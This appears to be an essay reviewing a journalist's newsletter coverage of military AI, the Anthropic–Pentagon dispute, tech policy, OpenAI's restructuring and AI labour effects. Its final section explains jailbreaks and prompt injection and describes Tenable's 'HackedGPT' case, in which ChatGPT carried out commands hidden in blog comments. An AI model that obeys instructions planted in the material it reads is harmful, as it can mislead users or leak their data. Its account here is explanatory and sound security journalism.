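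### Weapons that choose, and software that recommends

Arguments about AI in war often fail to distinguish between two kinds of system. One analyses data and proposes targets, and a person decides whether to attack them. The other is a weapon that, once launched, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. In the 2023 ebook *Generazione AI*, Frediani called the second kind "robots with a licence to kill", a phrase quoted in Valori's *L'intelligenza artificiale va al fronte* (2024). The article also discusses the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya's civil war had used such drones, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The experts did not establish that any of the drones had killed anyone on its own.

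Frediani's own writing on the war in Ukraine was mainly about hacking. *Il fronte cyber* (Frediani, Montegiove and colleagues, 2024), an ebook on Ukraine and the Middle East, covered subjects such as the IT Army, Kyiv's volunteer force of hackers. But one item in her issue of 25 February 2023 helps explain why armies want autonomous weapons. Turkish TB2 drones, celebrated in the first weeks of the invasion, had largely disappeared from the fighting. One theory was that Russia had put diplomatic pressure on Turkey. Another, which Frediani thought Google's analysts seemed to favour, was that Russian forces had learned to jam the drones' signals.

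Silvestri (2026), in *AI e guerra*, gives speed and resistance to jamming as part of the military case for autonomy, since a drone that can find its target without a signal is much harder to stop by jamming. AI can also improve accuracy. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, put the strike rate of small piloted drones in Ukraine at 30 to 50 per cent without AI and around 80 per cent with it, in a war where drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties. A side that is short of soldiers and shells will not easily give up that improvement. It does not require a machine to choose whom to kill, since software can steer a drone over the last stretch towards a target that its pilot has already picked.

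Flavio Pintarelli covered this side of the war for the site. One of his articles was about Brave1, the Ukrainian government's incubator for defence technology, which six Ukrainian institutions set up in April 2023, according to *SoftWar* (De Petra, 2024). In another, which Frediani presented to her subscribers without comment in June 2025, he argued that the invasion and the technology industry around it had created the conditions for military AI systems that are changing war in general.

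On 10 June 2026, a week after Frediani's death, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. This made the usual answer to fears of killer robots, that nobody was using them, out of date. Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, had given that answer about Ukraine in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, though she added "not yet". Bassani (2026), in *Il capitalismo ha armato le macchine contro di noi* ("Capitalism has armed the machines against us"), took the New Scientist report as evidence that such weapons had reached the battlefield and that somebody was making money from them.

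Israel's best-known systems in Gaza belong to the other kind. Legge Zero's *Guerra e prompt* names two of them, Lavender and Gospel. According to the Israeli magazine +972, Lavender marked people as suspected militants and Gospel proposed buildings to bomb. The magazine also reported that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined each target independently.

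Andrea Daniele Signorelli made this argument more generally on the site in April 2026. He wrote about Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that gathers military data on a map, and the language models that armies now use alongside such systems. In the extract that Guerre di Rete printed in its round-up, he argued that once speed becomes the overriding aim, the human is almost in the machine's way, and officers end up certifying choices the software has made. According to an analysis he quoted, language models make this worse because their answers are easier to get and harder to check than the data on Maven's map, which users have to inspect themselves.

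Advocates of these systems can fairly reply that tired officers working without software also make terrible mistakes, and that better analysis might spare civilians. It might if armies used the time saved to check targets more carefully, but they could just as well use it to attack more targets. In November 2025 Frediani quoted an article warning of that kind of war, which puts "computational efficiency" ahead of human judgement. Silvestri adds a danger at a higher level of command, citing a study in which five language models in simulated crises tended towards arms races and escalation more than is normal in simulations without AI.

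### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In her issue of 5 October 2025, Frediani reported that AI companies were seeking military customers. OpenAI had dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024 and had since made a deal with Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. Anthropic, which she described as having bet heavily on safety, had partnered with Palantir to supply American defence and intelligence agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic each had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth 200 million dollars. Frediani also cited a Reuters story about an internal army memo that found "fundamental security" problems in a battlefield network entrusted to Anduril and Palantir. In the same issue, she reported that Microsoft had cut off some cloud services to an Israeli defence unit after journalists revealed that military intelligence was storing millions of Palestinians' phone calls on its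 servers.

Less than five months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused an ultimatum from the Pentagon. According to Legge Zero's *La guerra di Dario*, Anthropic had until 17:01 on Friday 27 February 2026 to accept "any lawful use" of its model Claude. Otherwise it would lose the contract and the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of the whole defence industry. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic highlights two key risks*, the company said the talks had broken down over two exceptions it wanted, for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

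*Pentagon Standoff Is a Decisive Moment for How A.I. Will Be Used* (Satariano, Barnes and Frenkel, 2026) reported the Pentagon's position that a contractor cannot decide which lawful uses the government makes of a product. A democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a government but have no say over Anthropic's board. For Uren (2026), in *Is Claude Too Woke For War?*, the real question was who should set the rules for military AI. A "lawful use" standard still permits a great deal. For example, American agencies can buy data on people's movements, browsing and contacts from private brokers without a warrant, according to Yellow Tech's *Dentro lo scontro tra Anthropic e il Pentagono*. Anthropic's policy forbade using Claude to assemble such data, automatically and on a large scale, into complete profiles of people's lives.

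Vanessa Vos of the Bundeswehr University in Munich thought the Pentagon wanted to go beyond intelligence work to selecting and engaging targets with drones, according to Small Wars Journal's *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute?* (2026). She warned that AI can behave in ways nobody intended, which is why many people want meaningful human control over targeting.

Frediani devoted an issue to the subject, "L'AI va in guerra (c'era già, ma qualcosa è cambiato?)" ("AI goes to war (it was already there, but has something changed?)"). Reletter lists it without an exact date. It probably came out in late February or March 2026, because the dispute came to a head at the end of February and the April round-up includes no issue of hers. The listing shows only the title and a photograph of Amodei, so it doesn't reveal how she answered her question or whether she took Anthropic's side.

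The first half of her title was certainly right. Anthropic itself insisted that it had far more in common with the Pentagon than it had differences. L'Indipendente's *La guerra scatenatale contro dal Pentagono non basta a rendere buona Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company saying it was proud of its work for the military on intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. American forces were attacking Iran within days of the ultimatum. Ciacci's *Anthropic vs Pentagono* (2026), citing CBS News and the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude was processing data and summarising intelligence during the first waves of strikes.

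Anthropic's two exceptions were narrow. The surveillance exception covered Americans, so it did not protect Italian activists or journalists. The weapons exception covered only full autonomy, which left out everything Signorelli was worried about, because an officer who approves a list of targets that Claude helped draw up still formally makes the decision. The refusal hurt the company considerably and limited one of the most dangerous uses, but Anthropic still permitted most of what armies were already doing with language models.

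The legal fight was mainly about procedure. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill*, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction, and the government conceded in court that it had not followed the proper steps. Before the designation, it should have told Congress which milder measures it had considered. The government appealed. Six months after the clash, Sarno reported in *Anthropic vince sul Pentagono. Illegittima la messa al bando di Claude* that Anthropic had won and that the ban on Claude was unlawful.

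On 5 June 2026, Linkiesta's *Silicon Valley e intelligence, la linea che si assottiglia nei conflitti digitali* (2026) relayed reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model, to support cyberattacks on foreign networks, a use that neither of the two exceptions covered. Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the agency.

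## AI companies, work, elections and the security of AI models, 2023 to 2026

Eleven days after Donald Trump won the November 2024 US election, Frediani published an issue on what to expect from his technology policy. Big technology companies were then under pressure from regulators in both the US and the EU. Joe Biden's officials had opened competition cases or inquiries involving Google, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. In the week of her issue, the EU fined Meta almost 800 million euros for tying its Marketplace service to Facebook. The European Commission had also told X, Elon Musk's social network, that its blue ticks misled users because anyone could buy one. The Commission could fine X up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it confirmed that finding.

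### Technology policy under Trump

Frediani attributed most of the forecasts in the issue to think tanks and news sites. They expected Trump to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, with its protections for workers, consumers and civil rights most at risk. They also expected tighter controls on AI chip exports to China and possibly an end to the blacklisting of NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware.

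Her own analysis was mostly about Europe. She thought the tacit agreement between Washington and Brussels on regulating big technology companies could break down. She noted that the companies' executives had quickly congratulated Trump, including some who had once kept their distance from him. She wrote that they might have feared retaliation, but might also have hoped for an ally against European rules.

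In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly over its blue ticks, and Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the decision an attack on the American people. A month earlier Frediani had passed on an analysis, reported by Politico, which found that the digital industry was spending 151 million euros a year on lobbying the EU, a third more than two years before.

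The forecasts about America were less accurate. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day, as expected. But his administration blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer. By 13 October, according to the Guerre di Rete round-up, Frediani's headline was that China was now the one blackmailing the United States over chips.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an American company, withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The observers had also taken the promise of less regulation rather literally, though Frediani had left room for something like this when she wrote that it was unclear how much of Biden's system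 for overseeing AI would survive.

### Musk's satellites and the Italian government

In early January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Italy was in advanced talks with Musk's company SpaceX, which has since also become an AI company, over a 1.5 billion euro contract. SpaceX would provide encrypted telephone and internet services for the government, communications for the armed forces in the Mediterranean, and satellite links directly to mobile phones in emergencies. Bloomberg also reported that the intelligence services and the Defence Ministry had already approved the plan. The talks had reportedly resumed after the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, paid Trump a surprise visit in Florida.

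In *Italia, Musk e Ue*, her issue of 12 January, Frediani (2025) pointed out that Bloomberg had not reported a finished deal, and examined the government's defence. Meloni said that Italy had signed nothing and that relying on a private company would not be ideal, but that no public alternative existed. The defence minister, Guido Crosetto, said that the EU's satellite constellation, IRIS², would not be ready until after 2030, and that Italy could keep control of the encryption and routing of sensitive data.

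Frediani answered that the EU had two projects. IRIS², with more than 290 satellites and a total cost of 10.6 billion euros, would indeed take until about 2031. But GovSatCom, which would pool satellite capacity that European states and companies already had, was due to start in 2025 and be fully working by mid-2027. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament who had worked on the IRIS² law, said GovSatCom would cover most of what Italy wanted and that Italian taxpayers would pay twice. Frediani also complained that, after days of press conferences, nobody had explained what was wrong with the government's existing communications.

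A second negotiation at the same time concerned using SpaceX's Starlink service to bring broadband to remote areas that a delayed public scheme had not reached. Opposition members of parliament warned that one foreign company could end up with both jobs, and that its owner was about to take a role in the US government.

Frediani concluded that if Italy signed, SpaceX would win commercially, Musk politically and the US government strategically, while the European project would lose. It might take years to establish whether Italy would win or lose, and she thought the answer depended partly on how much one wanted to bet on Europe.

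Crosetto had a better case than this suggests. He had asked for low-orbit satellites, while GovSatCom was going to start with geostationary ones, which are so far from Earth that signals arrive with a noticeable delay. Satellites launched in 2030 also could not serve ships at sea in 2026. But his assurance about Italian encryption addressed only the risk that SpaceX would read the messages. The company could still cut off the service, and Italy would have had little to replace it with. In March 2025 Crosetto said the talks had stalled.

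### AI and the bargaining power of workers

In *L'AI, i lavoratori e i rapporti di potere* ("AI, workers and power relations"), her issue of 11 May, Frediani (2025) tried to work out why companies had begun to dismiss people because of AI when it had not yet brought the productivity they had promised. Her main evidence on productivity was a Danish study of chatbots and the labour market, which found that their economic effect was still minimal. Workers lost some of the time they saved to new tasks, such as teachers having to check whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework. Frediani noted that the study did not rule out larger effects later, and that Ars Technica, which had reported on it, also mentioned more optimistic papers.

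Duolingo, the language-learning app, announced that it would gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do. The head of Shopify, an e-commerce company, told teams that before asking for more staff they must show why AI could not do the job. The journalist Brian Merchant interviewed a writer who had lost work at Duolingo. The writer said the company had already replaced up to 100 people, starting with translators in 2023, and that its AI tool could not write lessons without human help.

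If that was true, Frediani asked, in what sense had AI caused the layoffs? She quoted Merchant's answer at length. He blamed a series of decisions by managers who wanted to cut labour costs and tighten their control. The writer Cory Doctorow went further and argued that the purpose of AI was to weaken workers in bargaining with their bosses. As a remedy, he proposed that technology workers join unions.

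The Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff had tried to join the Communication Workers Union. They were objecting to the company's military sales, not to layoffs, but Frediani connected the two issues. Technology workers had become easier to dismiss at a time when their employers were giving them more to object to.

The arguments about power were Merchant's and Doctorow's, though Frediani's choice of title suggests she found them persuasive. Apart from the companies' memos, she quoted nobody who thought the cuts made sense. In November 2024 she had introduced an article by Merchant as critical comment from the left, but this time she gave readers no such warning. That November issue also offers some independent support for the idea of AI as a pretext. In it she described a study of how American judges use software that estimates whether a defendant will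 reoffend or fail to appear in court. The judges tended to rely on a score when it helped justify a decision they already wanted to make. She warned that the study rested on only about thirty interviews.

A company that uses AI as a pretext to replace good writers with a bad tool, though, will sooner or later lose customers. If the tool is good enough, then AI really has replaced the writers. By late 2026 AI was good enough for far more tasks. The Danish researchers could measure only the chatbots of 2024 or earlier, whereas AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, twice the share in March.

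This doesn't show how many jobs have been lost. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. More of them reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses than a shrinking one, because the work had shifted to testing and checking. Something similar happened to the Danish teachers, though they saved much less time.

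Doctorow's point about bargaining still holds, because it does not depend on AI being bad at the job. An employer's threat to replace people becomes more credible as the software improves. His remedy is more doubtful, since a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. An extract that Guerre di Rete published on its site in September 2025 argued that companies like Amazon can also use AI against workers without replacing them, by putting machines in charge of people and making the people more like machines.

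### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. On 28 October 2025 it announced that it had completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. It could now give employees shares, raise money in ordinary investment rounds and list on the stock market. Frediani wrote in her issue of 2 November that the mask was off.

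The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake in the company, worth 130 billion dollars. Microsoft, which had invested more than 13 billion dollars since 2019, got 27 per cent, and other investors and employees held the rest. OpenAI said that the foundation controlled the business, but Frediani was sceptical. She reminded readers that the clash of 2023, in which the previous directors had opposed Altman's rush to commercialise AI, had left the foundation with a reshuffled board that supported him. She also quoted the business site Quartz, which argued that a non-profit board's control becomes largely a formality when the company's survival depends on satisfying investors. SoftBank, for instance, had threatened to cut its investment from 30 to 20 billion dollars unless OpenAI restructured by the end of the year.

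The foundation appoints the company's directors, which gives it much more say than a 26 per cent stake normally would. But the history supports Quartz and Frediani on how much this formal control matters. The old board also had formal control when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days because staff and investors took his side.

"Mask" is less fair, since it implies that OpenAI had been hiding what it was, when it had openly sold products and taken Microsoft's money for years. Quartz itself gave an ordinary reason for the change, which was that a non-profit could not raise the almost unlimited sums OpenAI needed.

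Frediani also questioned whether OpenAI's finances made sense. The company expected revenue of 13 billion dollars in 2025 and planned to burn through 115 billion by 2029. According to the Financial Times, it had signed contracts for about a trillion dollars' worth of computing power, some of them circular deals with suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD. Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing a stock market listing that might value it at up to a trillion dollars, and that it might file in the second half of 2026. A listing would require OpenAI to publish audited accounts, but not the training data Frediani had wanted to know about in 2023.

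OpenAI's revenue reached 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Its adjusted operating loss was 10.9 billion, so it was spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned. There were also signs that growth had paused. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put annualised revenue at about 50 billion dollars at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before.

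So the gap Frediani pointed to still existed, at a much larger scale. Concern about circular deals had also spread well beyond journalists. In November 2026, Reuters quoted the Bank of England describing AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

Signorelli's article on the AI bubble, which Frediani recommended in the same issue, has dated more. In the extract that Guerre di Rete printed, he wrote that the huge investments in language models were not producing notable economic results, which is no longer true of revenue. He also doubted that anyone had found a sustainable business model, and that doubt still applies to OpenAI.

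### Her novel, deepfakes and election rumours

In November 2025 Frediani told subscribers that her novel, *L'inganno dell'automa*, would be the starting point for a public discussion in Genoa about AI, "techno-political power" and the future. She did not describe the novel's plot or its treatment of AI. The novel would be poor evidence of her opinions anyway, because its characters may hold views she does not.

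The election falsehood that Frediani covered in most detail did not involve AI. After Trump's victory in 2024, some Democratic voters took up conspiracy theories nicknamed "BlueAnon", after the pro-Trump movement QAnon. One theory was that Musk had used Starlink to tamper with the vote. Frediani wrote that this was obviously false, not least because the voting machines had no internet connection. She also quoted the journalist Leonardo Bianchi as saying that Trump had repeated QAnon material thousands of times, while no Democratic member of Congress or official had adopted BlueAnon.

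Many of these rumours circulated on Threads, Meta's rival to X. The journalist Taylor Lorenz blamed Meta for demoting news there, which she argued left room for disinformation. That may be part of the explanation, but similar rumours have also spread widely on networks full of news. Frediani saw the episode more broadly, as a sign that the whole system of politics and information was gradually breaking down.

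It is unclear whether Frediani thought deepfakes had a large or small effect on elections. The Starlink story spread without one, but that does not mean she thought them harmless. In May 2025 she linked to a 404 Media report on scammers who use deepfakes in real time, though that concerns fraud rather than elections. Reletter lists an issue of the English edition called "The Struggle Against Deepfake and Disinformation", but gives only its title and standing introduction. Frediani made that edition with Signorelli, so she may not have written the article.

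### Security flaws in language models

People can attack a language model with ordinary words. In a jailbreak, the user phrases a request so that the model ignores the rules its maker trained it to follow. In a prompt injection, the victim is usually the user. Somebody else puts instructions into a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when it processes the text for the user. This is hard to prevent because the model receives the user's request and the other material as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from those in the material.

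L'Indipendente's *Sette vulnerabilità hanno messo a rischio gli utenti di ChatGPT* (2025) described an example from the security company Tenable, which published its findings as "HackedGPT". Tenable's engineers hid commands in the comments section of a blog set up for the purpose, and ChatGPT carried them out when it visited the page. The harm from such an attack depends on what the model can access. A chatbot that only writes text may mislead its user, while an agent with access to an email account could send the emails to a stranger.

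It is unknown whether Frediani considered these flaws more serious than ordinary cybercrime. Her 2025 issues on AI companies covered older kinds of security stories. The May issue covered a break-in at the maker of a modified version of the messaging app Signal that the Trump administration used. The November issue covered a former executive who had admitted selling his company's hacking tools to a Russian buyer. Two issues are too few to establish her view.

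Frediani did write about a less dramatic weakness, the tendency of models to make things up. In November 2024 she reported on Whisper, an OpenAI model that turns speech into text. OpenAI advised against using it in high-risk settings, but according to the Associated Press more than 30,000 doctors had started using a tool built on it by the company Nabla to transcribe and summarise patients' visits. Nabla said it knew the model could invent text and was working on the problem. Frediani was most astonished that nobody could compare a transcript with the original recording, because Nabla's tool deleted the audio for "data security reasons".

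Nabla's reason for not keeping the recordings has some merit, since a large archive of medical conversations is a likely target for criminals. But without the recording, a doctor who doubts a sentence in the notes can check it only against memory. Keeping the audio until the doctor has approved the transcript would largely solve both problems.
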